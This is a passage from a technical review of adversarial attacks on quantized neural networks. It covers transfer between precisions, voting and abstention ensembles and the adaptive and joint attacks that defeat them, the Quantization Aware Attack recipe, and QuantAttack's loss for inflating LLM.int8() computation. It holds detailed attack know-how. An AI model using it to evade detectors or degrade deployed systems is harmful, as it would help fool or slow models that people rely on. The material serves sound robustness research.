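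Networks with 1-bit weights and activations remain the exception. Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network kept at least 58% accuracy on CIFAR10 under every attack they transferred from full precision, and raising κ did not make the attacks more effective. This result cannot be attributed to precision alone, because they trained that network with a different quantizer from the 2- to 4-bit ones, and it was ten points less accurate than the full-precision network before any attack. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* tested its transferred patches only on networks of 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits, so it does not settle whether a larger perturbation would succeed against a 1-bit network.

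## Voting across precisions as a defence

Several researchers have tried to turn poor transfer into a defence. The argument has three premises:

1. An input crafted on one version of a network often fails on versions at other precisions.
2. Versions at several precisions therefore disagree about adversarial inputs more often than about ordinary ones.
3. A device that runs several versions can therefore filter out adversarial inputs by refusing to answer when the versions disagree.

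This defence assumes the attacker worked at a single precision and used an attack that transfers badly. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack inputs, crafted on full-precision networks, fooled the 8-bit versions almost as often as the originals, so a vote between the two would stop few of them.

### The agreement rule

Bernhard and colleagues built the defence from five of their separately trained networks: the full-precision one and the four with weights and activations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. They first measured how often the networks agree. Of the clean CIFAR10 images that the full-precision network classified correctly, 75% were also classified correctly by all four others. Of the FGSM inputs that fooled it, 31% also fooled all four others. The networks therefore disagreed more often on these attacked images, but they also disagreed on a quarter of those clean images.

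The device gives an answer only if at least m of the five networks choose the same label. Bernhard and colleagues set m = 4 for CIFAR10 and m = 5 for SVHN, and scored the defence with two measures:

prediction rate = inputs answered / all inputs

defence accuracy = 1 − (adversarial inputs answered wrongly / all adversarial inputs)

Defence accuracy therefore counts a rejected input as a success for the defender. On clean images, the prediction rate was 87% for both datasets, and 90% of the predictions were correct on CIFAR10 and 98% on SVHN. The table combines the two measures to show the outcomes per 100 CIFAR10 images. The adversarial images were crafted on the full-precision network.

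| Images | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78 | 9 | 13 |
| BIM | 9 | 56 | 35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14 | 40 | 46 |
| SPSA | 9 | 59 | 32 |

The defence stopped 60% of the Carlini-Wagner inputs and 44% of the BIM inputs, mostly by rejecting them. On SVHN it stopped more than 80% of the inputs from each of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA. Part of the difference probably comes from m, the number of networks that must agree. With m = 5, the defence rejects an input if any network disagrees. With m = 4, it can accept an answer that differs from the 1-bit network's, even though that network was the hardest to fool by transfer.

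On CIFAR10, the 1-bit network alone does better than the ensemble in some respects. It classified 79% of clean images correctly, about as many as the ensemble, and 64% of the images in each of the three transferred attacks. The ensemble gave fewer wrong answers on clean images (9% against 21%) but more under transferred BIM (56% against 36%).

### The cost of a rejected input

The full-precision network alone classifies 89% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly and 11% incorrectly. The agreement rule lowers the share of wrong answers by about 2 percentage points and the share of right answers by about 11. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the device can do without an answer. A phone can ask for another photograph or send the image to a server, but a drone that gets no answer about an obstacle still has to act. The rule also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the device from answering,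 because making the networks disagree is enough.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measured how often an 8-bit and a 6-bit copy of the same small language model disagree on ordinary questions. Both copies answered about half of the 8,398 multiple-choice questions correctly, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of them. A device that rejected every disagreement would refuse almost one question in six.

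Those refusals would also be poorly targeted at wrong answers. Khan and T used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The best disagreement score reached 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer, which measures how unsure the model is and needs no second copy. The study involved no attacks, so it is evidence about the defence's drawbacks, not about how well it detects adversarial inputs.

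### EMPIR

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) combined one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and took a majority vote, with no option to reject an input. They noted that low-precision networks often look more robust but lose accuracy on clean images, and hoped the full-precision network would restore it. They trained the networks from different random starting weights, using DoReFa-Net's rounding, and kept the low-precision ones to 4 bits or fewer. The ensemble needed less than 25% more computation and memory than a single full-precision network.

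Unlike Bernhard and colleagues, they assumed an attacker with full access to every member. Their CIFAR10 results, as the percentage of images classified correctly, were:

| Model | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-precision network | 75 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| EMPIR | 73 | 49 | 20 | 25 | 14 |

The budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD was 0.1, about three times the usual 0.03. BIM and PGD took the same number of steps of the same size, so they differed mainly in their starting points. The 11-point gap between them suggests that BIM was getting stuck near the clean image, a symptom of gradient masking.

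Some of the gain came from using three networks instead of one, as well as from mixing precisions. On MNIST under FGSM, a single full-precision network classified 14% of images correctly, three full-precision networks together classified 31%, and three low-precision networks together classified 57%.

### The adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used such attacks to break thirteen published defences, including EMPIR. For EMPIR they tried the simplest thing they could think of. They averaged the class probabilities of the three members,

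f̂(x)ᵢ = (f₁(x)ᵢ + f₂(x)ᵢ + f₃(x)ᵢ) / 3,

where fₖ(x)ᵢ is the probability that member k gives to class i, and ran 100 steps of PGD against this average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1, with 40 steps.

EMPIR gives a wrong answer as soon as two of its three members agree on one, so an attack that optimizes the average wastes effort on the third. Tramèr and colleagues knew this and planned to build a better attack if the simple one failed, but the simple one worked.

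Sen and colleagues had also averaged gradients, but only over the members that voted for the winning class. Under that rule, a member can drop out of the average once the attack fools it, and later steps may undo that progress. This may be why their attack was weaker than that of Tramèr and colleagues, though the latter also ran more steps and did not test the two changes separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a similar problem in an ensemble that does not rely on precision. The ensemble combined outputs in a way that resembled voting, which masked the gradients. Inputs crafted on a version that took a plain average worked better against the real defence than a direct attack did.

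### Why a joint attack works

An attacker who optimizes against all the members needs only a perturbation that harms all of them, and does not rely on transfer. Such perturbations can exist even when the members' gradients are unrelated.

Suppose there are K members whose gradients all have length g and are perpendicular to each other. To first order, a small perturbation of L2 length ε along one member's gradient raises that member's error by εg and doesn't affect the others. The average of the K gradients has length g/√K, so a perturbation of the same size along it raises every member's error by εg/√K. An attacker can therefore raise every member's error by εg with a perturbation √K times as large, or about 1.7 times for three members and 2.2 times for five. If the gradients partly agree, the perturbation can be smaller. To first order, the joint attack fails only if the gradients point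 against each other.

In practice the gradients differ in length, and the longest can largely determine the average. Ravikumar and colleagues call this gradient domination and correct for it by averaging the gradients' directions. Without such a correction, a joint attack may fail and make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

A rule that requires every member to agree is harder to beat than EMPIR's majority vote, because the attacker must push all of them to the same wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues mention such a rule for a different ensemble defence but leave open whether it would add robustness.

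### Switching precision at run time

A device can also keep one network and change its precision from one input to the next, which avoids storing and running several networks. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) takes a network already trained on adversarial inputs and rounds it to different precisions. It reports that attacks transfer poorly between the resulting versions. Its defence therefore picks a precision at random for each prediction, and also switches precision at random during training.

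*2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes chip hardware for the same kind of random switching, to improve both robustness and efficiency. An attacker who crafts an input at a single precision will often choose a different precision from the one the device uses. An attacker who knows the candidate precisions can avoid guessing by averaging over all of them, as in the joint attack on an ensemble.

Random switching is also weak against an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose an input works at only one of four precisions and the device picks a precision at random for each try. Each try has a 25% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of ten works is 94%. A camera that processes many frames a second gives an attacker many tries.

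The most recent test comes from speech recognition. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) switched models between three floating-point formats: FP32, which uses 32 bits, and FP16 and BF16, which both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and detail. The attacker tried to make the model transcribe a recording as a chosen sentence. For one model, inputs crafted at FP32 always produced the exact sentence at FP32, but at BF16 the transcript contained at least one error 83% of the time. However, the word error rate at BF16 was only 26%, so the transcripts still contained most of the attacker's words.

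Pizarro and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by measuring how much the three transcripts of a recording differ. On German speech, the AUROC for telling adversarial recordings from ordinary ones was between 0.86 and 0.94. They then crafted inputs against all three formats together. Every input produced the attacker's exact sentence, and the AUROC fell to 0.47–0.48, no better than guessing.

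The joint attack needed only slightly louder noise than the ordinary attack. The speech was 19 to 20 decibels louder than the added noise in the ordinary attack and 17 to 19 decibels louder in the joint one. By the formula above, perpendicular gradients would have raised the noise by about 4.8 decibels, so the three formats probably have fairly similar gradients.

Combining the detector with a second one made attacks easier to hear. When Pizarro and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each of the three formats, an attacker who evaded this check had to add noise nearly as loud as the speech, and in one case slightly louder. The detector still did no better than chance on these recordings, so the protection depends on a person hearing the noise.

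### Attackers who do not know the members

Bernhard and colleagues concede that their defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. It protects only against an attacker who has the full-precision network and does not know about the other networks. The results above apply to that attacker, and more than half of the BIM inputs on CIFAR10 still got past the defence.

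Keeping the members secret may also be difficult. Bernhard and colleagues note that an attacker could guess the likely compression from the device's memory and supported precisions. Only a few bitwidths are common, so the attacker could train stand-ins at several of them and craft one input against the whole set. Bernhard and colleagues crafted each input on a single network, so they did not test the defence against this attack. They also did not test it against an attacker who queries the finished ensemble and adjusts the input according to its outputs.

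Bitwidth may not be the best basis for choosing ensemble members. Ravikumar and colleagues choose them by measuring how poorly adversarial inputs transfer between them. In their experiments, transfer was clearly worse when the source and target had different architectures, while rounding weights or activations did not consistently reduce it. A defender who wants networks that fail on different inputs may therefore gain more from mixing architectures than from mixing precisions, although an attacker who knows the members can still optimize against all of them.

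## Transfer to a different architecture from a low-precision source

An attacker who does not know a target's precision often does not know its architecture either. In tests by Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), reported in *Quantization Aware Attack*, a difference in precision lowered transfer between models with the same architecture. But when the architectures differ, they recommend crafting inputs on a 2-bit source, because it gave the best average success.

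### Two ResNets at six precisions

Yang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, image classifiers of the same family with 18 and 34 layers. They trained both on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and quantized them with APoT. APoT makes each quantization level a sum of powers of two, which places the levels closer together near zero. The attack was MIM, a momentum method, with a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063). The table gives attack success rates in percent by the target's bitwidth.

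| Source → target | 32 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| 32-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| 2-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 83.0 |
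| 32-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| 2-bit ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| 32-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.7 | 85.7 |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 |

Across architectures, the 2-bit source has the higher average in both directions, but four of the six targets have 5 bits or fewer, and it helps most on those. From ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, its advantage grows from 2 points on the 32-bit target to 15 points on the 2-bit target. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, it is 2.5 points behind on the 32-bit target and 11 points ahead on the 2-bit target. Yang and colleagues write that the 2-bit ResNet-18 source falls behind only on the 32-bit target, but their table shows it slightly behind at 8 bits too. Between these two networks,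 matching the target's precision still helps when the architectures differ, and a 2-bit source gives little or no advantage against a full-precision target.

The contrast between same and different architectures is also weaker than claimed. Within each architecture, inputs from the 2-bit source again have the higher average success rate, and they transfer better to the 32-bit model than 32-bit inputs do to the 2-bit model. Inputs from 2-bit ResNet-18 fooled the 32-bit version 91.8% of the time, against 85.4% in the opposite direction.

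The last two rows suggest that retraining, which lower bitwidths usually need, may account for much of the drop in success at 5 bits and below. Success from the 32-bit ResNet-34 drops by 20 points between the 8-bit and 5-bit targets, then barely changes down to 2 bits. If rounding erased the perturbations, the losses should keep growing as the levels get coarser. Instead, the 32-bit and 8-bit networks behave like each other, as do the four networks at 5 bits and below. Retraining may also account for much of the loss that Bernhard and colleagues measured on CIFAR10.

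### Why the rates exceed those of earlier studies

Bernhard and colleagues called transfer between precisions weak, yet even the most mismatched pair of ResNet-18 networks here gave at least 85% success. On CIFAR10, the two studies nearly agree. Yang and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-20 with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, and fooled its 4-bit version 73% of the time and its 2-bit version 62%. Bernhard and colleagues used BIM with a budget of 0.03 and made their 4-bit network answer wrongly 74% of the time and their 2-bit network 68%. The architectures and quantizers differ, so the match is partly luck, but the results don't conflict. Bernhard and colleagues called theirs weak in comparison with near-total success on the source network.

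Several features of the ImageNet experiment push the rates up:

- The budget is twice as large.
- MIM transfers better than plain iterative attacks, as Dong and colleagues found.
- The images have 299 by 299 pixels, which gives the attacker 87 times as many values to change as a CIFAR10 image does.
- With a thousand classes, many of them similar, there is usually a wrong label close by.

*Breaking TinyML* offers some evidence that attacks lower accuracy less when the model has fewer classes. Its PGD inputs cut the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR10 classifier by 47 points, but cut that of an 8-bit person detector, which has two classes, by only 10. The paper attributes the difference partly to the detector having no other wrong classes near the image.

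Transfer between full-precision networks depends heavily on the attack settings. In *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Real-World Adversarial Attacks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255, and the resulting inputs had a 28% success rate against ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues reached 90% from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, also at full precision. This difference is much larger than any effect of precision in the table.

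Some of the difference may come from how the two studies counted successes. Ye and colleagues used only images that both networks classified correctly. Yang and colleagues define success as any answer other than the true label, so mistakes the target would make without an attack may add to their rates, especially for low-bit targets. Comparisons between two sources on the same target are more reliable because those mistakes count equally for both.

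Shrestha and Großmann also reported poor transfer, but with weaker attacks, smaller images and a different quantizer. None of the studies varied the budget, attack, dataset and quantizer one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Whether a shared architecture helps

Shrestha and Großmann also tested transfer between architectures. They crafted inputs on ResNet20 and ResNet32, each at full precision and at six lower bitwidths, and tried them on ResNet44, a deeper network of the same family, at the same seven precisions. They then tried the ResNet20 inputs on an 11-layer convolutional network with 4.5 million parameters, about 17 times as many as ResNet20. Transfer was no better when source and target shared an architecture. Most of their attacks transferred badly to every target, so a different architecture could hardly reduce transfer further.

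Source precision had a more consistent effect. The 1-bit ResNet20 was again the best source of universal perturbations and the full-precision ResNet20 the worst, on both ResNet44 and the 11-layer network. This adds evidence for low-precision sources from a different dataset, quantizer and attack, although Bernhard and colleagues' results for FGSM and BIM suggest the opposite.

The ImageNet table allows a similar comparison with an attack that does transfer. For ResNet-18 targets at 2 to 5 bits, a full-precision source with the target's own architecture does 3 to 5 points better than the full-precision ResNet-34. For ResNet-34 targets at those bitwidths, the difference ranges from 1.5 points worse to 2.8 points better. At 8 bits, a source with the target's own architecture does 11 and 17 points better because its weights are also nearly the same as the target's, which helps the attacker much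 more than a shared architecture alone.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have similar designs, and larger differences in design do affect transfer. Yang and colleagues also used VGG-16, which is older and lacks a ResNet's shortcut connections. MIM inputs made on VGG-16 at full precision fooled VGG-19 96% of the time but ResNet-152 only 38%. This agrees with Ravikumar and colleagues, who found transfer clearly worse between architectures. But the pattern is not symmetrical, since inputs from ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-50 equally often, about 76% of the time.

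### Quantization aware attack

Yang and colleagues then built a source that works at two precisions. Their quantization aware attack (QAA) trains a single network so that its error stays low both at full precision and at 2 bits:

minimize over w and β: Σᵢ [ J(f₃₂(xᵢ; w), yᵢ) + J(f₂(xᵢ; w, β), yᵢ) ],

where w stands for the weights, β for the quantizer's scales and offsets, and J for the error on image xᵢ with label yᵢ.

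Applying this formula literally causes trouble in the batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations using a stored mean and variance. These statistics differ so much between a full-precision and a 2-bit network that one stored set does not suit both. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the weights at 2 bits throughout and switch only the activations, which the network rounds after batch normalization. What the formula treats as a full-precision network is in practice a network with 2-bit weights and unrounded activations. The attack then has three steps:

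1. Start from a finished 2-bit network.
2. Fine-tune it for one pass through the training data. Round the activations for every other batch of images and leave them unrounded for the rest.
3. Craft the input with an ordinary iterative attack, such as MIM, and switch the activations in the same way from one step to the next.

A version for post-training quantization skips the fine-tuning. It uses an already quantized network and alternates between rounded and unrounded weights and activations while crafting the adversarial input.

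#### Gains on ImageNet and CIFAR10

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues tested three groups of targets: seven ordinary full-precision networks, five networks trained on adversarial inputs as a defence, and nine quantized networks with 2 to 8 bits. The table shows average success rates, in percent, from a ResNet-34 source. CIM is a stronger attack that adds image transformations, such as shifting and rescaling, to MIM.

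| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 58.2 | 23.3 | 81.9 |
| MIM with QAA | 79.1 | 34.6 | 93.7 |
| CIM | 88.9 | 73.8 | 94.1 |
| CIM with QAA | 93.5 | 82.6 | 97.7 |

Adding QAA gives a large gain with MIM and a much smaller one with CIM on ordinary targets, where CIM already leaves little to improve. CIM alone also beats MIM with QAA in every column. On ImageNet, an attacker who could either transform the images or use QAA, but not both, would do better to transform the images.

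The quantized targets used QDrop, a post-training method, while the source used a different quantizer, so the attack did not depend on the two quantizers matching. With VGG-16 as the source and no fine-tuning, the gain was smaller. QAA raised MIM's average on the quantized networks from 71% to 80%, excluding the three targets that are versions of VGG-16.

On CIFAR10, CIM did worse than plain PGD, while QAA still helped. Yang and colleagues combined QAA with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and attacked eleven quantized networks of five designs. Average success rose from 56% to 79% with a ResNet-20 source, and from 42% to 81% with ResNet-56.

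Two of these targets were 1-bit networks, which had resisted transferred inputs best in Bernhard and colleagues' tests. With ResNet-56 as the source, the success rate rose from 36% to 77% on a 1-bit Network in Network and from 34% to 80% on a 1-bit AlexNet, both older designs. Mistakes that the targets also make on unaltered inputs may account for part of these rates, but they can't explain the rise, since each target stayed the same. The resistance of 1-bit networks therefore depends at least partly on the source.

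#### Separating precision from the rest of the method

The 2-bit source alone does not account for most of the improvement. Yang and colleagues ran MIM on the QAA network with its activations fixed in one state and compared the results with those from untouched networks. They appear to have swapped the labels of the two sources, because the numbers given for ResNet-18 match the main results for ResNet-34. The table uses the corrected labels and gives the average success rate, in percent, on the seven ordinary ImageNet targets.

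| Source used for crafting | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| 2 bits, no fine-tuning | 65.4 | 59.7 |
| QAA network, unrounded activations only | 66.4 | 59.3 |
| QAA network, 2-bit activations only | 71.0 | 63.2 |
| QAA network, alternating | 79.1 | 71.7 |

With ResNet-34, lowering the precision adds about 7 points, fine-tuning adds another 6, and alternating between the two states adds 8 more. With ResNet-18, the same steps add about 3, 4 and 8 points. Alternating probably helps because an input must work against the source in both states, so it relies less on quirks of either state. In that respect, QAA resembles crafting inputs on two closely related source models. It beat simple combinations of a 32-bit and a 2-bit ResNet-34 on all but one target.

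The extra training is not enough by itself. Yang and colleagues tried other ways of fine-tuning, including one at low precision only and one that applied the two-precision objective to a full-precision network, but none matched QAA.

The same experiment offers better evidence for the 2-bit source than the comparison of two ResNets. All seven targets have full precision, yet the unmodified 2-bit sources still beat their full-precision versions on average, mostly because of gains on targets from other families. The 2-bit ResNet-34 beat its full-precision version by an average of 9 points on the five Inception-type and VGG targets, but by only 2 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The 2-bit ResNet-18 gained 5 points on the first group and lost 2 on the second. A low-precision source thus seems to help against a full-precision target mainly when the target's design is very different from the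 source's. Yang and colleagues do not draw this distinction, and seven targets are few to base it on.

### Why a low-precision source might help

Yang and colleagues attribute their results to less quantization shift, better gradient alignment and a flatter loss. The table shows their ResNet-34 measurements related to the last two, alongside the success rates on ordinary targets. Sharpness measures how quickly the source's error falls when the adversarial input changes slightly, so a lower value means a flatter loss.

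| ResNet-34 source | Average gradient cosine | Sharpness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.1180 | 146 | 58.2 |
| 2 bits | 0.1196 | 61 | 65.4 |
| QAA | 0.1250 | 59 | 79.1 |

#### Gradient alignment and quantization shift

The cosine, averaged over 16 targets of different architectures and precisions, hardly changes. To first order, a transferred perturbation's effectiveness is proportional to the cosine, so QAA's perturbations should be about 6% more effective than those from full precision, and those from a plain 2-bit source about 1% more effective. These percentages do not convert directly into success rates, because a small increase in effectiveness can move many images across a decision boundary. Still, alignment is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 points.

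Yang and colleagues call QAA's advantage statistically significant because the largest standard deviation in this experiment was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A value that small shows that repeating the calculation gives the same answer, but not whether the advantage would hold for other images or targets.

A cosine as low as 0.118 does not prevent transfer. It is far above chance, since two random directions in an image of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.002. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) also found that adversarial patches can still transfer when gradients are much less aligned. The cosine between gradients at 32 bits and at lower precision fell from 0.28 at 8 bits to 0.13 at lower bit widths, but patches crafted on 32-bit CIFAR10 networks still fooled the 2-bit versions 73–77% of the time, compared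 with 83–89% for the 32-bit versions.

For quantization shift, Yang and colleagues measured how far an adversarial input moves the activations in each layer of the target:

divergence = ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖₂ / ‖fₖ(x)‖₂,

where fₖ(x) is the output of layer k for the clean image and fₖ(x′) its output for the adversarial one. In ResNet-34 targets with 2 to 5 bits, QAA inputs caused more divergence than inputs from a full-precision source, though less than a direct attack. But any input that fools a target more effectively is likely to disturb its activations more, whatever the reason. The targets also shared the source's architecture, so the measurement does not address transfer between architectures.

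#### Loss flatness

The idea behind the flatness explanation is that the error surfaces of two networks have similar shapes but do not line up exactly. *LGV* (2022), which proposes a transfer attack that combines many snapshots of one source, calls this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. Suppose that, along one direction, the source's error peaks at x* and falls away as

J(x) = J* − (k/2)(x − x*)²,

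where k measures how sharp the peak is. If the target's error has the same shape but its peak lies a distance Δ away, an input at the source's peak loses kΔ²/2 when it transfers. With Δ = 0.5, a peak with k = 8 loses 1 unit of error and a flatter one with k = 2 loses only 0.25.

Yang and colleagues measure sharpness around an adversarial input x′ as

100 · (J(x′) − min J(x′ + η)) / (1 + min J(x′ + η)),

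where the minimum runs over all changes η that alter no value by more than a small radius. The figures in the table use a radius of 0.001. By this measure, the 2-bit ResNet-34 is less than half as sharp as the full-precision one, which fits its better transfer. But QAA is scarcely flatter than the plain 2-bit source, and it succeeds 14 points more often. At half the radius, the plain 2-bit source is even slightly flatter. Flatness may explain the benefit of a 2-bit source over a full-precision one, but it cannot explain the benefit of QAA over a 2-bit source.

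VGG-16 does not fit well either. QAA cut its sharpness from 195 to 58, a larger reduction than on ResNet-34, but average success on the six ordinary targets other than VGG-16 rose by only 6 points.

The measurement uses a radius of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image and about a sixtieth of the attack's budget, and it is probably much smaller than the mismatch between two architectures. Yang and colleagues also search for the minimum by following gradients. Rounded activations can make that search fail, which would make a low-precision network seem flatter than it is. *LGV* warns that some kinds of flatness are useless, since a surface with no gradient would be perfectly flat but would stop gradient-based attacks.

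Attacks that deliberately seek flat regions provide more direct evidence. Ye and colleagues imagine an attacker who has full access to a model on an edge device, such as a phone, and wants to fool a different model in the cloud. Their attack looks for an input x′ that maximizes

J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖₂,

so that it favours high error on ground that is nearly level. The number λ sets how much flatness counts. To estimate the slope around x′ in many directions, the attack adds small random changes to the image and averages the resulting gradients.

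The gains varied with the source and target models. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 8/255, success on ResNet-18 rose from 28% with PGD to 51%, and success on the transformer Swin-T rose from 13% to 24%. With a transformer source, ViT-b/16, success rose from 32% to 37% on ResNet-18 and from 22% to 25% on Swin-T. The paper's headline improvements of 7% to 32% are relative to the best rival attack and equal 1.5 to 14 percentage points. Although its title refers to diverse compute platforms, the paper reports no results for quantized models. Its results support flatness as a cause of better transfer between architectures, but they do not show that low precision produces the kind of flatness that improves transfer.

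Theory gives flatness a limited role too. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derive an upper bound on the change in an adversarial input's error between source and target. The bound has three parts:

- the difference between the two models around the clean image;
- the slope at the adversarial input;
- the curvature at the adversarial input.

Reducing the slope alone can leave the curvature high, so a flat input is not guaranteed to transfer well, although an upper bound cannot prove that a particular input will fail. The bound also does not separately require the source and target to share an architecture. Fan and colleagues conclude that the source mainly needs to make predictions close to the target's, which is consistent with the small benefit of a shared layout in the ResNet table.

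*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) treats flatness and gradient alignment as competing goals. When a source is trained on adversarial inputs with a small budget, it quickly becomes smoother and loses little alignment, and transfer improves. With larger budgets, smoothness stops improving while alignment continues to fall, and transfer gets worse. A 2-bit ResNet-34 seems to avoid this trade-off, since its sharpness fell by more than half and its average cosine did not fall. This is the best available evidence that low-precision sources transfer better because they are flatter, but it comes from one architecture and one quantizer.

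### Transformers and newer tests

Yang and colleagues used only ResNets and VGG networks as sources, because few other pretrained quantized models were available. Their targets were also convolutional networks. Inputs from convolutional networks transfer less easily to transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. In the tests of Fan and colleagues, momentum inputs from a full-precision ResNet50 fooled the convolutional DenseNet121 88% of the time, but a ViT only 43% and a Swin transformer 56%. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also treats the two kinds of network as having significantly different vulnerabilities, and argues that transfer succeeds only if the source's weaknesses resemble the target's.

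The 2-bit sources helped most against architectures least like their own, so they might also help against transformers, but none of these studies tried it. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* attacked quantized transformers with patches crafted at full precision. On Swin-S, success fell from 92% at 32 bits to 62% after post-training quantization to 8 bits, and on DeiT-B from 94% to 65%. A loss of about 30 points is surprising because Costa and Pinto found almost none at 8 bits for strong attacks on small convolutional networks. Success fell nearly as much with a percentile-based calibration method designed to exclude extreme activations, which is evidence against the explanation that a few extremes stretched the quantizer's range and made its steps coarse.

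The same paper tested patches across convolutional architectures on CIFAR10. A patch from a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled ResNet-56 84% of the time at 32 bits and 75% at 2 bits. On VGG-19, the rates were 79% and 70%. Changing the target's architecture and reducing its precision to 2 bits lowered the success rate by similar amounts, and neither stopped the attack. All the patches in this test came from 32-bit models, so it didn't measure how well patches from a low-precision source transfer.

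*Breaking TinyML* (2026) also crafted its inputs at full precision. It used ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1 models that it had trained to imitate the target, a smaller ResNet, on 50,000 of the target's answers. With a budget of 8/255, PGD left the 8-bit target with 38% accuracy and the full-precision target with 40%. An attacker who can collect that many answers seems to need neither the target's architecture nor its precision, at least at 8 bits. *Breaking TinyML* did not test 2-bit or 3-bit networks, for which Yang and colleagues found the largest benefit from a low-precision source.

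## Inputs that slow a quantized model down

An adversarial input can also reduce the computational savings that quantization brings. The integrity attacks above aim for wrong answers, whereas an availability attack increases the computation needed to produce an answer that may well be correct. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number or size of requests do little to stop such an attack, because the extra work comes from a single input of ordinary size.

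An attack that slows a model down needs a model whose running time depends on its input. Static quantization leaves little to exploit, since every image of a given size goes through the same arithmetic at the same precision. LLM.int8(), a dynamic method, sets at run time which calculations use 8 bits and which use 16.

### How LLM.int8() chooses the precision

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *LLM.int8()* for large language models, where a few features have unusually large values. They found at most seven such features in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Setting these features to zero worsened perplexity by 600–1000%, so rounding them coarsely would harm the model's predictions. LLM.int8() keeps them in 16 bits and processes more than 99.9% of the values in 8 bits.

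The input to a layer is a matrix with one row for each word or image patch and one column for each feature. In every quantized layer, the method follows four steps:

1. Find every column that contains at least one outlier, a value above 6 or below −6.
2. Multiply those whole columns by their matching weights in 16 bits.
3. In the remaining columns, scale each row so that its largest absolute value becomes 127, and round to whole numbers. Do the same for each column of weights, then multiply the two in 8-bit integers.
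4. Convert the integer result back to 16 bits and add the two parts.

Take an input with three patches and four features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Patch 2 | −2.0 | **7.5** | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Patch 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.2 |

Only the 7.5 exceeds the threshold, but −0.5 and 0.9 are also moved into 16 bits with it. Suppose the weights for one output are 0.6, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.3. For patch 2, the 16-bit part is 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. The other three inputs become −127, 25 and 70, and their weights become 76, −127 and 38. Their rescaled product is −1.261. The sum of the two parts is 0.239, and the exact answer is 0.23.

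If the 7.5 were 5.9, all twelve values would stay in 8 bits. One large value in each column, in any row, would put all twelve into 16 bits. The vision transformers in the experiments below have 197 rows, one for each of 196 patches and one for a summary of the image, so a single outlier can move 196 other values into 16 bits.

### How QuantAttack creates outliers

QuantAttack, by Baras and colleagues, tries to create an outlier in as many columns as possible. It is a form of PGD with a different loss. In each column of a layer's input, it takes the four largest values and penalizes those still below the threshold:

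L_quant = Σ over layers [ 1/(4h) · Σ (|x| − 70)² ],

where h is the number of columns and the inner sum runs over the selected values with |x| < 6. A second term keeps the model's M class scores near those for the clean image:

L_cls = (1/M) · Σₘ ( fₘ(x + δ) − fₘ(x) )².

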